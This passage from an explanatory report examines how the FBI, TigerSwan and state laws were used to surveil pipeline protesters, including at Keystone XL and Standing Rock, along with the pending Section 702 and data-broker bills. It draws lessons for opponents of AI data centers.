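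The attorneys general wrote that the directors of the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency had just confirmed buying Americans' location data. They also described Webloc, a tool licensed by Immigration and Customs Enforcement that tracks the phones within an area drawn on a map. With data from brokers, an agency could easily use such a tool to track the phones at a town hall during a data center hearing, though there is no evidence that any agency has done so.

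Brokers often label phones with codes instead of names, and agencies have cited this as a protection. The protection is weak because a phone that spends every night at one address usually belongs to someone who lives there.

The First and Fourth Amendments restrict the government, not private firms, so a company's guards don't need a warrant to follow an activist or a reason to keep a file on her. They still have to obey laws on trespass, harassment, recording and licensing. Courts treat a private search as a government one if the police directed it, but not if the company acted on its own and then offered the police the results.

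### Bills that would close the gaps

Congress has considered several bills on purchased data, but they have become part of a dispute over foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government make US providers hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. These include messages exchanged with Americans, and the FBI can search for the Americans' messages without a warrant.

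Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection can continue until 17 March 2027 because a court had already approved a year of it. After that, the government would have to rely on the older part of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*.

| Proposal | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Ban agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get | Passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never took it up |
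| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Ban federal purchases of Americans' data, require a warrant for their messages under Section 702, and renew the section for four years | Pending |
| SAFE Act | Restrict warrantless searches under Section 702 and purchases from data brokers | Pending |
| Renewal of Section 702 through the annual defense bill | Restore the law, possibly without a warrant rule | Undecided as of 18 November |

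The summary of the Government Surveillance Reform Act comes from the office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, one of the bill's sponsors. An earlier attempt at reform, a 2024 amendment to require a warrant, failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie, according to POGO, a government watchdog group.

Its supporters may do better in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Representative Jim Himes, a leading supporter of renewal, said a law passed by the next Congress would be "very different" (Starks, 2026, *Don’t put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill*). Himes wants the current Congress to act, while 27 civil liberties groups want it to wait. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major changes, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Any bill that hasn't passed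 by early January will have to start again in the new Congress.

The ban on purchases matters more to critics of AI than the warrant rule, because nearly all opponents of a local data center carry phones and few write to foreign intelligence targets. The FBI's reported searches for Americans' data under Section 702 also fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). These bills are not designed to stop police from reading public posts or companies from compiling their own files.

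### The FBI and Keystone XL

The fight over the Keystone XL oil pipeline tested the FBI's rules. Activists from the group Tar Sands Blockade tried to stop the pipeline's construction in Texas by locking themselves to equipment and climbing trees that workers were about to cut down. These tactics were nonviolent, though often illegal.

The FBI's Houston office opened an inquiry into the activists in late 2012 or early 2013, depending on the account. The Guardian and Earth Island Journal revealed it in 2015, using more than 80 pages of FBI files obtained through a records request. Adam Federman, who co-wrote the investigation, described the files in Democracy Now!'s *As Internal Docs Show Major Overreach, Why Is FBI Spying on Opponents*.

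FBI agents in Houston went more than eight months without the approvals that the bureau requires for a sensitive matter. During that time they searched databases for the activists' names, reviewed local police reports about them and communicated with informants who gathered information from them, according to a New York Times account excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. In its own files, the FBI called this "substantial non-compliance".

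The FBI admitted the breach and said it had corrected the problem once it found out. But it also said its review had not found the original reason for the assessment improper. If that was right, the agents could have done much the same work legally by getting two signatures. The rule they broke required a lawyer to review the case, which has some value, but it did not require agents to suspect the activists of violence.

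The files also contain the best evidence that infrastructure status might matter. In one document, the FBI called the pipeline "vital to the security and economy of the United States" because it was part of the oil and gas industry. That wording is close to the legal definition of critical infrastructure, but the government had not yet decided whether to approve the pipeline's northern section. By the same reasoning, an agent could call a data center vital while the town council is still deciding whether to allow it.

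The same document described environmental extremists as people who believed that the promise of jobs and cheaper oil had overshadowed debates about pollution, wildlife and property rights. Mike German, a former FBI agent, said this description would include almost anyone who watches the evening news.

Houston agents also promised to share "pertinent intelligence regarding any threats" with TransCanada, the company building the pipeline. The FBI had held a strategy meeting with TransCanada before the Houston inquiry began. A participant told Type Investigations (2014), a nonprofit newsroom, that opposition to the pipeline was among the biggest concerns raised at the meeting, along with terrorism and environmental activism. He thought it important that police and oil companies "worked hand in hand". Boguslaw fears a similar relationship between the FBI and AI companies. The relationship with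 TransCanada developed in a designated sector, but that doesn't show that the company needed the designation to get a meeting.

### TigerSwan at Standing Rock

Opponents of the Dakota Access Pipeline faced much more intrusive surveillance, mostly from a private firm. In 2016, thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota to block the pipeline, which they believed threatened the tribe's water. After guards attacked protesters with dogs that September, the developer, Energy Transfer Partners, hired TigerSwan, a firm that had started as a US military and State Department contractor, to oversee its security.

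The Intercept's *Leaked Documents Reveal Counterterrorism Tactics Used at Standing Rock* (2017) is based on more than 100 internal documents that a TigerSwan contractor leaked and over 1,000 other documents that reporters obtained through records requests. TigerSwan called the movement "an ideologically driven insurgency with a strong religious component" and compared the protesters to jihadist fighters.

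Its operatives used false names to join protest camps and activist groups. They collected photographs and license plate numbers, and kept files on "persons of interest". Anthropic uses almost the same phrase for its own process, but the phrase is common in corporate security. The intelligence firms that Boguslaw described in August offered to do research and scan posts, which is far less intrusive than sending spies into a camp.

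TigerSwan showed how carelessly a firm can decide who is suspicious. Gary Tomlin, a 63-year-old freelance reporter who usually covered a school board in Illinois, set out to drive the length of the pipeline and write about it. Guards tracked him from state to state, and an analyst decided he was hiding his true intentions.

Law enforcement received much of this information. Within weeks, TigerSwan had a liaison inside the police operations center in North Dakota, and it sent briefings to sheriffs. An official in the US attorney's office watched protesters through live video from the pipeline company's helicopter. At a meeting in March 2017, TigerSwan discussed persons of interest with three FBI offices, Homeland Security and members of a Joint Terrorism Task Force, and it wrote that the FBI was "very receptive".

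North Dakota's fusion center belonged to what its members called the "Intel Group". The group had about seven people, including FBI and Justice Department staff, and monitored social media in particular. A police spokeswoman confirmed its role. Reading public posts was legal, but keeping files on peaceful protesters in a federally funded database would not have been. The published documents show a lot of information sharing, but it is unclear what the fusion center itself stored.

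In one exchange, a sheriff's deputy emailed other officers, including two FBI agents, about a woman the deputy described as "strong Shia Islamic". The information had come from "company intel". A police force that investigated someone because of her religion would risk a lawsuit like the one in New York, but here the company collected the information.

Some pipeline opponents committed serious crimes. Two activists, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, burned construction equipment and cut through valves with torches in Iowa and South Dakota. A company facing such attacks has every right to hire guards and call the police. But months of surveillance along the pipeline had not led to either woman being arrested or charged before they announced in July 2017 that they had done it.

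Constitutional limits did little to restrain TigerSwan, and a state licensing board challenged it most directly. TigerSwan had operated in North Dakota without a security license, claiming to provide only management and IT consulting. The board rejected its application in December 2016 and later sued. In 2020 TigerSwan settled for $175,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The Intercept (2020) reported that documents released that year showed how another of its operatives had infiltrated the camps.

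The FBI's Omaha office also had a file that evidently referred to three people from Fairfield, Iowa, who had been arrested at a protest against the pipeline (Type Investigations, 2018). This time the bureau labeled the case a "Sensitive Investigative Matter," which calls for closer review, but the label did not stop it from keeping a file.

### Pennsylvania's bulletins

In an earlier case, Federman said, Pennsylvania's homeland security office used an FBI bulletin to justify monitoring people who opposed gas drilling. The FBI's domestic terrorism unit had written in 2010 that environmental extremism would become a greater threat to the energy industry, although the industry had so far seen only minor vandalism and trespassing.

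The state ended the program after it became public, according to the ACLU. The state's embarrassment thus protected those activists sooner than a court could have. The Philadelphia analysts who wrote about data centers in 2025 also relied partly on federal reports, so they could have repeated the state's mistake.

### State critical infrastructure laws

After Standing Rock, many states increased the penalties for trespassing at or damaging critical infrastructure. These laws have their own lists of protected facilities, so a federal designation of AI as critical infrastructure would not change them. A state can add data centers to its list on its own.

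Oklahoma passed the first of these laws in 2017. It makes entering a listed facility with intent to damage it a felony, and someone who does damage it can get ten years in prison. A court can fine an organization that conspired with the offender ten times as much as the individual. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, based a model bill on the law, and roughly twenty states now have similar laws.

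Neither Oklahoma's original list nor the one Louisiana adopted in 2018 names data centers. Legislatures can amend these lists in any session, and it is unclear how many other states have added data centers by name. A prosecutor could also argue that a data center falls under a broader category. Oklahoma's list, for example, includes some telecommunications facilities.

Both states' laws cover power plants and substations, so protesters who walked onto the site of a gas plant that powers a data center could face much heavier penalties than if they had walked into the data center. Louisiana's law also covers listed facilities under construction, when protests are most likely. In Richland Parish, where Meta is building one of the country's largest data centers, the utility Entergy has been building gas plants to power it.

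In 2018, sheriff's deputies and other officers arrested more than a dozen people, including a journalist, under Louisiana's law over protests against the Bayou Bridge oil pipeline. Unauthorized entry carried up to five years in prison. The local prosecutor declined to pursue the cases in 2021, after the defendants had faced possible felony charges for nearly three years.

These laws can also make surveillance easier to justify. A sit-in by six people at an ordinary building site is a minor trespass. If the law makes the same sit-in a felony, police who hear of the plan have a serious crime to investigate and a better reason to store the organizers' names. For critics of AI who worry about legal labels, state legislatures therefore matter at least as much as the White House.

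### Did designation make the difference?

The effect of designation is hard to isolate in the pipeline cases because energy was a designated sector before any of them began, leaving no earlier period for comparison. But neither the FBI nor TigerSwan needed the designation to act, since the FBI opened the Houston inquiry under its ordinary guidelines and TigerSwan worked under a private contract.

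County sheriffs also reacted very differently to the same pipeline. TigerSwan praised officials in Lee County, Iowa, where higher bail might discourage protesters, and complained that officers in Calhoun, Boone and Webster counties were reluctant to arrest trespassers. The designated sector was the same in all four counties, so the difference most likely came from the officials themselves.

Agencies have watched many people who had nothing to do with critical infrastructure. The ACLU described FBI agents infiltrating a peace group handing out antiwar leaflets in Pittsburgh. Police have also collected posts by critics of AI without the designation ARI wants in place.

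Designation probably made surveillance of pipeline opponents a little easier, mainly by giving officials a respectable reason for it. The Houston document shows that at least some FBI staff considered a controversial private project a national interest. They might have done so anyway, since oil mattered to US security long before the list of sectors existed. The Intercept's *FBI Invokes National Security to Justify Surveillance of Tar Sands Protestors* (2015) noted that President Obama's Arctic strategy also treated oil as part of national security. Money and persistence seem to have mattered more than designation at Standing Rock, where the developer could pay people to collect intelligence every day and offer it to any willing agency.

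AI companies have at least as much money, but the comparison with pipelines is imperfect. A pipeline's opponents gather along a single route, where a company can concentrate its guards and informants. Opponents of data centers are spread over hundreds of towns and mostly work through hearings and votes. Infiltrating them would be expensive and reveal little, since most of what they do is already public. Software that scans posts is much cheaper, so surveillance of AI's critics is more likely to be broad and shallow than to resemble TigerSwan's.

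TigerSwan also had to send people into the camps to learn what protesters were saying in private, while an organizer who asks a chatbot to help plan a march gives the AI company those details herself. No evidence has emerged that an AI company has searched its users' conversations to learn what protesters are planning. If one did, the organizer's main protection would be the company's own privacy policy, because the Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure to others but does little to stop a company from reading what it stores.
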